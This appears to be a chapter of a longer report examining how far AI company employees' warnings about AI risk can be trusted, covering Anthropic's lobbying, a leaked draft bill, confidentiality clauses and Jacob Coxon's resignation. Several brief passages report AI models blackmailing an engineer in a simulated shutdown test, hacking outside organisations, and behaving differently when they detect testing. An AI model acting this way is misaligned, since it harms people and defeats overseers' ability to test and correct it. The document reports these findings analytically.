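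Warnings can also be good for business. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that extinction is a more comfortable subject for Silicon Valley than surveillance or the use of AI in war.

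In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, but also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The warning is weak evidence of what the executives believe. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to include any plausible risk.

### How much a warning should change someone's mind

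A listener can allow for these interests by asking how likely the speaker would have been to give the same warning if there were no danger. Let *D* be the claim that a serious danger exists and *W* the fact that someone warns of it. Then

$$P(D\mid W)=\frac{P(D)\,P(W\mid D)}{P(D)\,P(W\mid D)+P(\text{not-}D)\,P(W\mid \text{not-}D)}$$

Suppose a legislator starts by giving the danger a 5% chance. (All the figures here are invented.) A company spokesman then warns her about it. She thinks he would do so with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real, but also with a probability of 0.6 if it were not, because warnings bring his employer attention. Her estimate should rise only slightly:

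$$\frac{0.05\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.8+0.95\times 0.6}\approx 6.6\%$$

Now suppose the warning comes from an engineer who will lose money and friends by giving it. The legislator thinks such a person would speak up with a probability of 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.03 if it were not. Her estimate should rise much further:

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.3}{0.05\times 0.3+0.95\times 0.03}\approx 34.5\%$$

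The engineer is less likely than the spokesman to report a real danger, but her warning is much better evidence because she rarely gives a false one. She is ten times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, compared with only 1.3 times for the spokesman.

A sincere warning isn't necessarily strong evidence, because an engineer who joined the company already convinced of the danger might give the same warning whatever she found there.

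The engineer must also be able to tell whether the danger is real. A ratio of ten is plausible if she says her company skipped a safety test, because she could have seen that happen. It is much harder to justify if she says AI will probably cause extinction, since nobody, including AI company employees, has shown an ability to judge that.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation, partly because it can keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

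The accusation combines two claims, that Anthropic exaggerates the danger for commercial reasons and that it would profit from the rules it wants. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejects the first. After years of listening to companies' claims about themselves, he thinks Clark and Dario Amodei are sincerely concerned. This is only a reporter's impression, but some of Anthropic's harshest critics share it. Albergotti quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that the staff are genuinely worried and thinks this makes the company hypocritical. Shapira argues that by building AI anyway, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it.

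The second claim could be true even if the first is false. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists sincerely supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the laws closed legal shops that day. An AI developer could both support a law for moral reasons and profit from it.

A few days after Sacks's attack, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. The Californian law that Anthropic had supported also places its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $500 million a year, which spares nearly all start-ups. This is a good answer about start-ups, but Anthropic has other rivals, and it campaigns for limits on exports of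 advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese developers.

By November 2026 the charge had grown to cover open-weight models as well as chip exports. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, argued that Anthropic had used fear to turn Washington against both, and had hired former Biden administration officials to help. These facts show that the company had a motive and put effort into lobbying, but not that the dangers are imaginary.

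Wilcox also cites, as proof of hypocrisy, that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of an extreme simulated shutdown test. Anthropic published that result itself, which could be read as honesty or as publicity. If every disclosure counts as marketing and every silence as a cover-up, no evidence could clear the company, so it is more useful to examine in detail what Anthropic has asked for.

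### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's bill

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026, about ten weeks before the flotation. He called for outside evaluators inside AI developers, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, he also wanted to preserve the American lead during a slowdown by controlling chip exports and cracking down on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model.

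Some of these proposals would hurt Anthropic more than others. A coordinated slowdown would restrain both Anthropic and the companies trying to overtake it. Export controls and action against distillation would mainly hurt Chinese competitors. Outside evaluation could hurt Anthropic most, because evaluators might find something embarrassing, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. By mid-October it had given the testing organisation METR the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed this but objected that six people can't audit a company of that size. Krell works for a firm that sells AI security, so he also has an interest in more checking, but his numbers are easy to verify.

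Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave the least generous reading. He told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement to slow down.

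In the autumn someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to people in Washington. Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours podcaster, examined how it would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model:

1. Only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a stop order, and only from one federal court in Washington.
2. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that no milder measure would work.
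3. The judge would decide from scratch, without deferring to the regulator.
4. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent. The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents, which would undo most of the main laws in California, Illinois and New York. A loosely drafted clause made it seem that states might also lose the power to halt a dangerous model, though as written they would have kept it. The bill would apply only to harms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

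The draft would have given every large developer a single set of national rules and made it hard for anyone to stop them. Sacks had accused Anthropic of something slightly different, which was spreading fear to crush its rivals. A company doing that would presumably ask for heavy rules that only it could meet. The draft's approach is also a form of capture in the broad sense, and a more familiar one, since companies in many industries prefer one national regulator to fifty state ones.

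There is also an innocent explanation for the draft. Trump administration officials had been openly hostile to Anthropic during 2026, and Wiblin accepts that the company had reason to fear giving them broad discretion. But he points out that the bill could have let state attorneys general petition the same court. This would have kept the high standard of proof that protects Anthropic from political attacks, without leaving one federal official to decide whether to bring a case. If Anthropic refuses such a change, fear of the administration will no longer explain much of the draft.

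Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, put the bill last in a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. Other reasons included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and a letter to Congress in which it blamed its models' hacking of outsiders on a misconfigured test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei conceded that the bill and the letter could have been handled better, defended the changed promise as necessary flexibility, and considered the computing deals ordinary business. His main defence was that in the past year Anthropic had delayed the release of its Mythos model, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies, clashed with the Pentagon, and supported a Californian safety law when doing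 so was politically dangerous.

Mowshowitz agrees that these actions were expensive, though he thinks circumstances left the company little choice in several cases. The actions are better evidence of its motives than any essay, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have avoided most of them. But they can't show that the draft bill was good, because someone who has made real sacrifices for a cause can still misjudge how much power other people should have over them.

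### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before Anthropic's flotation, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, a short attack on the company. It accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, weakening its own commitments, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported about 80 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* later reported more than 1,000.

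The signatories agree on little else. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), a Brazilian news report, names the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow alongside Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. Steven Pinker also signed, despite his scepticism about doom scenarios. A person can evidently think Anthropic is behaving inconsistently without believing its technology will kill anyone, so the number of signatures is very weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

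The signatories also have interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on the open-weight models that Anthropic is accused of trying to restrict. Neither interest makes the statement false, and many of the other signatories have no obvious stake. Exame notes that the statement criticises Anthropic's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. Readers can check some of that conduct, such as the change to the promise to pause. The charge of self-serving lobbying depends more on interpretation, although the leaked bill supports it.

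### What sincerity can settle

Palisade Research published its interviews with AI developers' staff on frominside.ai, and had filmed ten more, still unreleased, when SMARTmania described the project. The staff insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing, and complained that their employers celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers that they should absolutely be suspicious of what she said because the company pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies would not stop building AI just because he had left. Nanda may be right, but his argument is convenient for him, because it lets him keep a well-paid job that he might otherwise feel obliged to give up.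 His situation fits Thompson's definition even if he is honest, because it makes it easier for him to conclude that he should stay.

In TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All by the End of* (2026), Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, attributes developers' willingness to continue developing AI partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief that they are racing against less responsible companies. This admission about his own employer is more informative than a general warning because Anthropic has no obvious reason to want him to make it.

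These statements make it very hard to believe that the fear is only a marketing campaign. But Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Both accounts may be true, because a company can advertise its employees' sincere beliefs.

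### What staff are not free to say

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal things like trade secrets or unpublished test results. Most companies have good reasons for this. An AI developer, for instance, would be reckless to let staff publish the details of an unfixed security flaw. A non-disparagement agreement forbids an employee to criticise the company, even using only public information, and mostly protects the company's reputation.

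In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story came out. A post discussed in *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* alleges that Anthropic also put such a promise in severance agreements and dropped it only after OpenAI was criticised. An Anthropic co-founder called the agreements ambiguous, but the post disputes that description.

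Google DeepMind staff raised the same complaint in November 2026. Dozens joined an internal discussion of a non-disparagement clause that many had signed to be hired, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in the Bulgarian article *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите от изкуствения интелект*. They weren't sure Google could enforce it, but one thought it was meant to intimidate people. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned over the company's military work, told the BBC that staff feared retaliation. Google replies in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* that it has channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

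Staff also have informal reasons to keep quiet. In 2024 some told the consultancy Gladstone AI that if they spoke out publicly they would probably lose their influence over decisions inside the company, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 may have strengthened such fears. The three said the company gave each of them a different, weak reason. OpenAI later referred to a more serious breach of trust but did not say exactly what it was, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair.

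These restrictions make silence weaker evidence of safety. In the invented example, the engineer would speak up with a probability of 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.03 if it were not. If the engineer says nothing, the legislator should lower her estimate from 5% to about 3.7%. Suppose a non-disparagement clause silences nine out of ten people who would otherwise have spoken, so the probabilities fall to 0.03 and 0.003. A warning is still ten times as likely if the danger is real, so it should still raise the estimate to 34.5%. But silence should now lower it only to about 4.9%. A developer that binds its staff this way can't fairly cite their silence as evidence that there is no danger.

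Confidentiality restrictions make conflicts of interest matter more. An employee who isn't allowed to describe what she has seen can only say that she is alarmed, so listeners can't examine her reasons and have to rely on her character and motives.

### Advocates outside the companies

People who don't work for a developer can have similar conflicts. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which helped write the California bill SB 1047. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models. Opponents of the bill pointed out in July 2024 that a law requiring safety tests and audits could bring Gray Swan customers. Hendrycks then gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to give up theirs. He stayed on at Gray Swan as an unpaid adviser.

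Hendrycks had worked on AI safety for years before Gray Swan existed, so his shares in it can't explain why he worried about AI. They could have influenced his view of how much testing the law should require, but he removed that doubt by selling them. Another connection, to Elon Musk's company xAI, bears on the MisAnthropic Statement because xAI is a rival of Anthropic. He became a safety adviser there in 2023 for one dollar a year and no shares, so he has almost nothing to gain financially, though loyalty to colleagues can influence people too.

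Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and US government adviser, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. The nonprofit oversees the company and owns part of it (about 26% after a restructuring in October 2025), so it will have more to spend if OpenAI prospers. When he took up the post, Christiano said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level, according to Ghaffary (2026) in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Two months later he was still warning of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194*.

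So the appointment didn't silence him, and a director's criticism of OpenAI is more informative than his praise would be. His conflict of interest is most serious when he judges OpenAI itself. If he tells Congress that the company has become safe enough, legislators should want confirmation from someone who isn't on its board.

Some donors to AI safety work also own stakes in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. Wilcox notes that Moskovitz's philanthropy also helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in major newsrooms. Anthropic's founders could now become much larger donors. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth at least $112 billion by NPR's figures. That is hundreds of times what Open Philanthropy had given for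 AI risks by the end of 2021, though the founders may well give most of the money to other causes.

The Center for AI Safety argues that charities hesitate to criticise Anthropic because they hope for some of this money. It calls Anthropic's leaders roughly the sole funders of AI safety work, which is hard to reconcile with how much of that work Moskovitz's foundation has funded. The incentive is real, but it hasn't prevented public criticism. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

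Sceptics of existential risk need the same scrutiny. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, calls fears about it a distraction. Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company built on an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if investors conclude that those models are a dead end. Andrew Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups. Sacks kept some technology investments under official waivers while he worked in the White House.

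The likelihood calculation applies to them too. Suppose a chip seller would dismiss the danger with a probability of 0.90 if it were real and 0.95 if it were not. His dismissal should lower a 5% estimate of the danger only to about 4.7%. If he called for a halt to training large models, which would reduce his sales, that would deserve close attention.

### Disclosure, divestment and recusal

Medicine has the best evidence on whether such interests matter. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable conclusions about 34% more often than other studies, although they scored about as well on standard quality checks. In a 1998 analysis of 106 review articles on passive smoking, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found that 94% of reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded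 that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of the rest.

These findings are a strong reason to doubt a developer's claim that its own product is safe, but a weaker reason to doubt its staff when they say the product is dangerous, because the money in the medical studies encouraged reassuring conclusions. Researchers haven't yet made a similar comparison for warnings about AI.

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view suggested values to them. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested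 about $20 when the volunteer didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when the volunteer did.

Disclosure seems to have made the advisers exaggerate more, perhaps because they expected volunteers to discount the advice, or felt that volunteers who had been warned were responsible for their own guesses. The volunteers did discount the advice, but by too little, and their guesses were worse than when the conflict was secret. Phuong's invitation to distrust her is admirable, but this evidence suggests that viewers who hear it may still not know how much to discount what she says.

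People can also be too suspicious of sources with a conflict of interest. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if the summary named an industry sponsor, even when the trial was rigorous. A legislator who ignored everything that developers' employees said would make the same mistake, and would not hear from most of the people who have seen unreleased models.

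Divestment, or giving up the interest, is more reliable when possible. It worked reasonably well for Hendrycks, and Coxon has pledged to donate his Anthropic shares, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*. An employee can sell shares when the rules allow it but can't give up her salary without leaving. A promise to donate is also weaker than a sale, because a founder who intends to give away 80% of her shares can still do more for the causes she cares about if the share price rises.

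Recusal means taking no part in a decision, but it would be wasteful to exclude developers' staff from the whole discussion. They could report what their models did in tests, hand over the records and answer questions, while people without a stake in any developer decided how strict the law should be and who could order a company to stop. Under this arrangement, Congress would have welcomed Anthropic's evidence about dangerous models, and someone else would have drafted the section on stop orders.

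## What did the resignation of Jacob Coxon show about credibility?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Within days senators, chief executives and television presenters were discussing him. Because others had already made most of his claims about AI, much of the argument was about what he knew, what he stood to gain and who was helping him.

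### From mathematics to Anthropic

Coxon is British and was 27 when he resigned. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted in Hindustan Times, says he won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and went to Cambridge. He then joined a circle of London "rationalists", members of a largely online community that values rigorous reasoning. He briefly tried commodity trading, and in 2023 he joined OpenAI through a six-month residency for people who had never worked in AI.

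At OpenAI he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. "Jacob is building the brain," a former colleague, Will DePue, told the newspaper, adding that someone else then teaches it how to behave. DePue remembered him as a "normal researcher" who talked about safety no more than others did.

Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's first report. He found the company's safety work sincere, but decided that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

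### The posts of 8 September

Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives", and that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He said executives toned down their fears for the press.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates much of Coxon's thread into Turkish, including his proposals. Coxon thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American developers to agree on a pace of development. He was less hopeful about a global race, and said that preventing one might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions instead of staying quiet.

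Several current employees backed him within about a day. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks wrote "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar replies, including one from Anna Wang of Anthropic, who called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

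When Zeteo copied the posts, Hubinger's had 40.2 million views and the Coxon post he was endorsing had 24.1 million. Many people therefore probably saw the warning together with a senior insider's endorsement. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reported 115 million views for the resignation post, and Asianet Newsable later reported more than 170 million for the thread. View counts don't show how many people agreed with the posts or read them to the end. Coxon appeared on Fox News and CNN the next day, and on 17 September he gave the interview in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

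### How industry and government responded

Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang admired his courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI, according to the conservative outlet RedState. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed.

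Four days after the posts, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also came out in support of pacing. The profile in Hindustan Times credits Coxon with starting this reckoning, though it also says he set off a reaction to worrying developments that were already accumulating. The second description is more accurate, because more than 1,300 employees had asked in July for the means to slow AI research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training after their models attacked outside organisations. Coxon probably influenced when the executives spoke more than what they believed.

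### What he was in a position to know

Three years of pretraining research qualify Coxon to talk about how quickly models are improving and how they behave. According to Free Press Journal, he told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them and take it into account. He said this had become routine in his work. Other researchers can check this claim. It matters because a safety test reveals much less if the model behaves differently when it detects the test.

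Coxon could also report what colleagues said in private, although he had little time to learn about Anthropic. Axios reported that he worked there for four months. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), from another conservative outlet, says less than two months and quotes a commentator who had dated a photograph of Coxon at a conference to 8 July. An employment record would settle how long he was there, but even four months is a short time to judge a company of more than 5,000 people.

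Coxon acknowledged that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was objecting to the race, not reporting misconduct. He may well be right about how competition affects companies, but an economist or an accident investigator would know more about it.

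Building models gave Coxon no special ability to judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and he had not studied the subject. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. People will be able to check that forecast soon, provided he says what losing control would look like.

### Was he worried before he started?

Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and the book helped form his fear of rogue AI. Townhall reports that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, one of Dustin Moskovitz's foundations, under a programme concerned with the long-term future. Someone who accepts the standard arguments as a teenager may use them to interpret later events, so Coxon's alarm is weaker evidence than the alarm of someone who used to disagree and changed their mind.

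But he didn't join the industry to warn about AI. He spent years making models more capable, and he stayed in pretraining when a friend argued that it could be dangerous for the world. Friends didn't think he was especially likely to quit for ethical reasons. He said he had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, and that models then improved at mathematics much faster than he expected. Part of what changed his mind was evidence he understood well, but the rest was apparently a judgement about governments, a subject in which he has no particular expertise.

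Three of the six members of Coxon's Olympiad team went to work for AI developers. One of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team in late August with a similar warning. The two resignations may not independently confirm each other, because the men had known each other since they were teenagers and may have been influenced by the same people and books. The staff who supported Coxon online had also selected themselves. An employee who thought he was exaggerating had less reason to join in, so an anonymous survey of each company's staff would be a much better test of what Marks said about seniority.

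### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Accounts of Coxon's employment differ, but in each of them he left before then, and he told Axios that he no longer gained anything by raising the company's valuation. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Coxon had pledged to donate his Anthropic shares, which is hard to reconcile with this because Coxon seems to have had none to give.

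Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI and hasn't disclosed how many he has. At a Stanford event in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether the shares undermined his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed they were "blood money", said he liked money, and said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything.

He admitted that this answer lost him the moral high ground, but the shares are a poor reason to dismiss his warning. If governments slowed AI development as he wants, OpenAI would probably be worth less, and so would his stake. Under the likelihood calculation, a warning counts for more if it could cost the speaker money than if it could earn him money. He has more to gain from fame and a possible career in advocacy, and selling the shares wouldn't remove either interest. He also told Reich that he wasn't sure he had been right to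 resign and might go back to an AI developer.

### Who was helping him?

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Some of these people quickly spread his posts. According to Townhall, Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, reposted him within 15 minutes.

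On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with "any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon answered, "Not at all." He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he hadn't worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before he posted it. Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, pointed out that this left many loopholes, since he might have worked with individuals, or with organisations afterwards. RedState reports that Coxon also told the Post about a group chat of some ten people who helped to spread the announcement.

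On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been arranging Coxon's interviews. In a summary that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, Pirate Wires argued that the public should know who was behind Coxon's warning because it was affecting how the country regulates AI. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately answered the publication's questions.

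The accusations against him rest on evidence of very uneven quality.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| DEY tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September | An email that Pirate Wires reviewed |
| DEY was working with Coxon | Two unnamed people |
| DEY had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to overlap with the announcement | One unnamed person |
| The announcement was part of a well-funded operation to win support for Democrats to regulate AI | An inference by partisan commentators from his funding, his sudden audience and who reposted him |

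If the email is genuine, DEY was seeking interviews for Coxon on the same day he told Baier he had no outside help. Unless the firm was acting without his knowledge, his answer of "Not at all" was misleading. His statement to the Post could still be true, because the email is from the day after his announcement. If the claim about Soares is right, someone at DEY knew of the announcement beforehand, but that wouldn't prove the firm had planned it. Coxon had already asked people in the AI safety community for advice, and DEY works with the institute Soares runs, so the firm could have heard the news informally.

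A list of connections is far from enough to show a political operation, because links are easy to find between people in this debate, even between opponents. DEY's clients have included Timnit Gebru, one of the AI safety movement's fiercest critics. The firm has also advised the Stanford institute that hosted the event where Reich embarrassed Coxon about his shares.

### Coordination, sacrifice and being right

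Even if everything Pirate Wires reported is true, the fact that Coxon had help with the press does little to show whether he is sincere, because both sincere and insincere people have good reason to get such help before accusing two very rich companies. A commenter on Althouse's blog made the related point that people in a coordinated campaign may well believe what they say. Even Townhall concedes that its findings don't necessarily disprove Coxon's claims.

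Coordination does affect how much weight other people's support should carry, because reposts from people Coxon had consulted aren't independent agreement, however many there are. If he knowingly misled Baier, listeners also have some reason to be careful about anything only he can confirm, such as what a colleague told him in private. He could still sincerely fear extinction even if he wasn't fully frank about his publicity.

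Treating Coxon's sacrifice as proof that he is right is just as mistaken. Linus Pauling took large doses of vitamin C himself, which showed that he believed in it but not that it worked. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" to make humanity's survival 1% more likely. He probably meant it, but if he gave up his shares, nobody would know any more about the danger.

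### What his statement added

Coxon disclosed no new documents, and he rejected the label "whistleblower" because he thought he was only saying in public what researchers already discussed in private. He mostly described what people inside two companies believe, which gives investigators less to examine than an employee's report of a skipped safety test would.

This was still useful, because many people suspected that the developers' warnings were marketing. Hubinger, Marks and Wang confirmed Coxon's description under their own names while still working at Anthropic, so its credibility no longer depends on his honesty or on who booked his interviews. Legislators who had dismissed the staff's fear as a sales technique should now take it more seriously. Those who already thought the staff were sincere learned very little, and the confirmation doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

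The endorsements also agree less than they appear to. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers ten years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI found the pace of development "frankly terrifying" but said he didn't know what probability to give literal extinction. Someone who says AI "could kill us all" might put the chance at one in two or one in ten thousand, so nobody can tell how far these people agree until each gives a probability and a date.

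Congress could learn more from Coxon by asking about his work than by asking about existential risk. He could describe what a model did when it detected a test, how often this happened and who at the company knew. OpenAI and Anthropic have records of such tests, and a committee could request them.

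## What makes the public trust or distrust these experts?

Most people who heard Jacob Coxon's warning had no way to check it, so they judged him instead. He knew how AI developers train their models, but he also owned shares in OpenAI and had given Fox News an answer that may have been misleading. Researchers who study trust treat competence and integrity as separate judgements, because a competent person can still be untrustworthy.

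### Competence, honesty and goodwill

The standard account of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whose actions one can't monitor or control. They argued that it depends on how the truster judges the other person's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Integrity means keeping to principles the truster accepts, such as telling the truth. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive.

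The public will probably see an employee of an AI developer as competent, at least when she talks about how models behave. Her honesty is harder to judge, because a confidentiality agreement may keep her from saying everything she knows. Her shares in the company also put her goodwill in doubt.

If a researcher resigns from an AI company, listeners may think better of her motives, but her expertise starts to go out of date because she no longer sees the newest models. A university scientist may have no shares to protect, but she has probably never tested an unreleased model.

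### What the polls ask

Polls on AI rarely ask about all three judgements. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how much people trust the leaders of AI companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll on whether the companies have done enough to prevent harm. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) came closest to measuring goodwill, by asking why companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said the companies want to gain power and replace workers. Smaller majorities said they want to make scientific and medical advances, so many people think the companies have both kinds of motive.

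Two other polls asked about scientists in general, without mentioning AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether scientists act in the public's interest, a question about goodwill. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked whose verification would make people accept information as factual, which has more to do with competence and honesty. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether government had done enough to regulate AI.

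| Poll of US adults | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they had not |
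| Pew Research Center | Published January 2026; 5,111 | Confidence in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public" | 77% at least a fair amount |
| AP-NORC | 29 July to 10 August 2026; 1,036 | Who would have to verify information for people to be very or extremely likely to consider it factual | Scientists 49%, an academic institution 39%, federal agencies 19%, a business 13% |
| CBS News, with YouGov | 13 to 15 May 2026; 2,064 | Whether government policy will make sure AI is used appropriately | About two-thirds said probably or certainly not |
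| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July 2026; 1,320 | Whether government has done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI | 68% too little |

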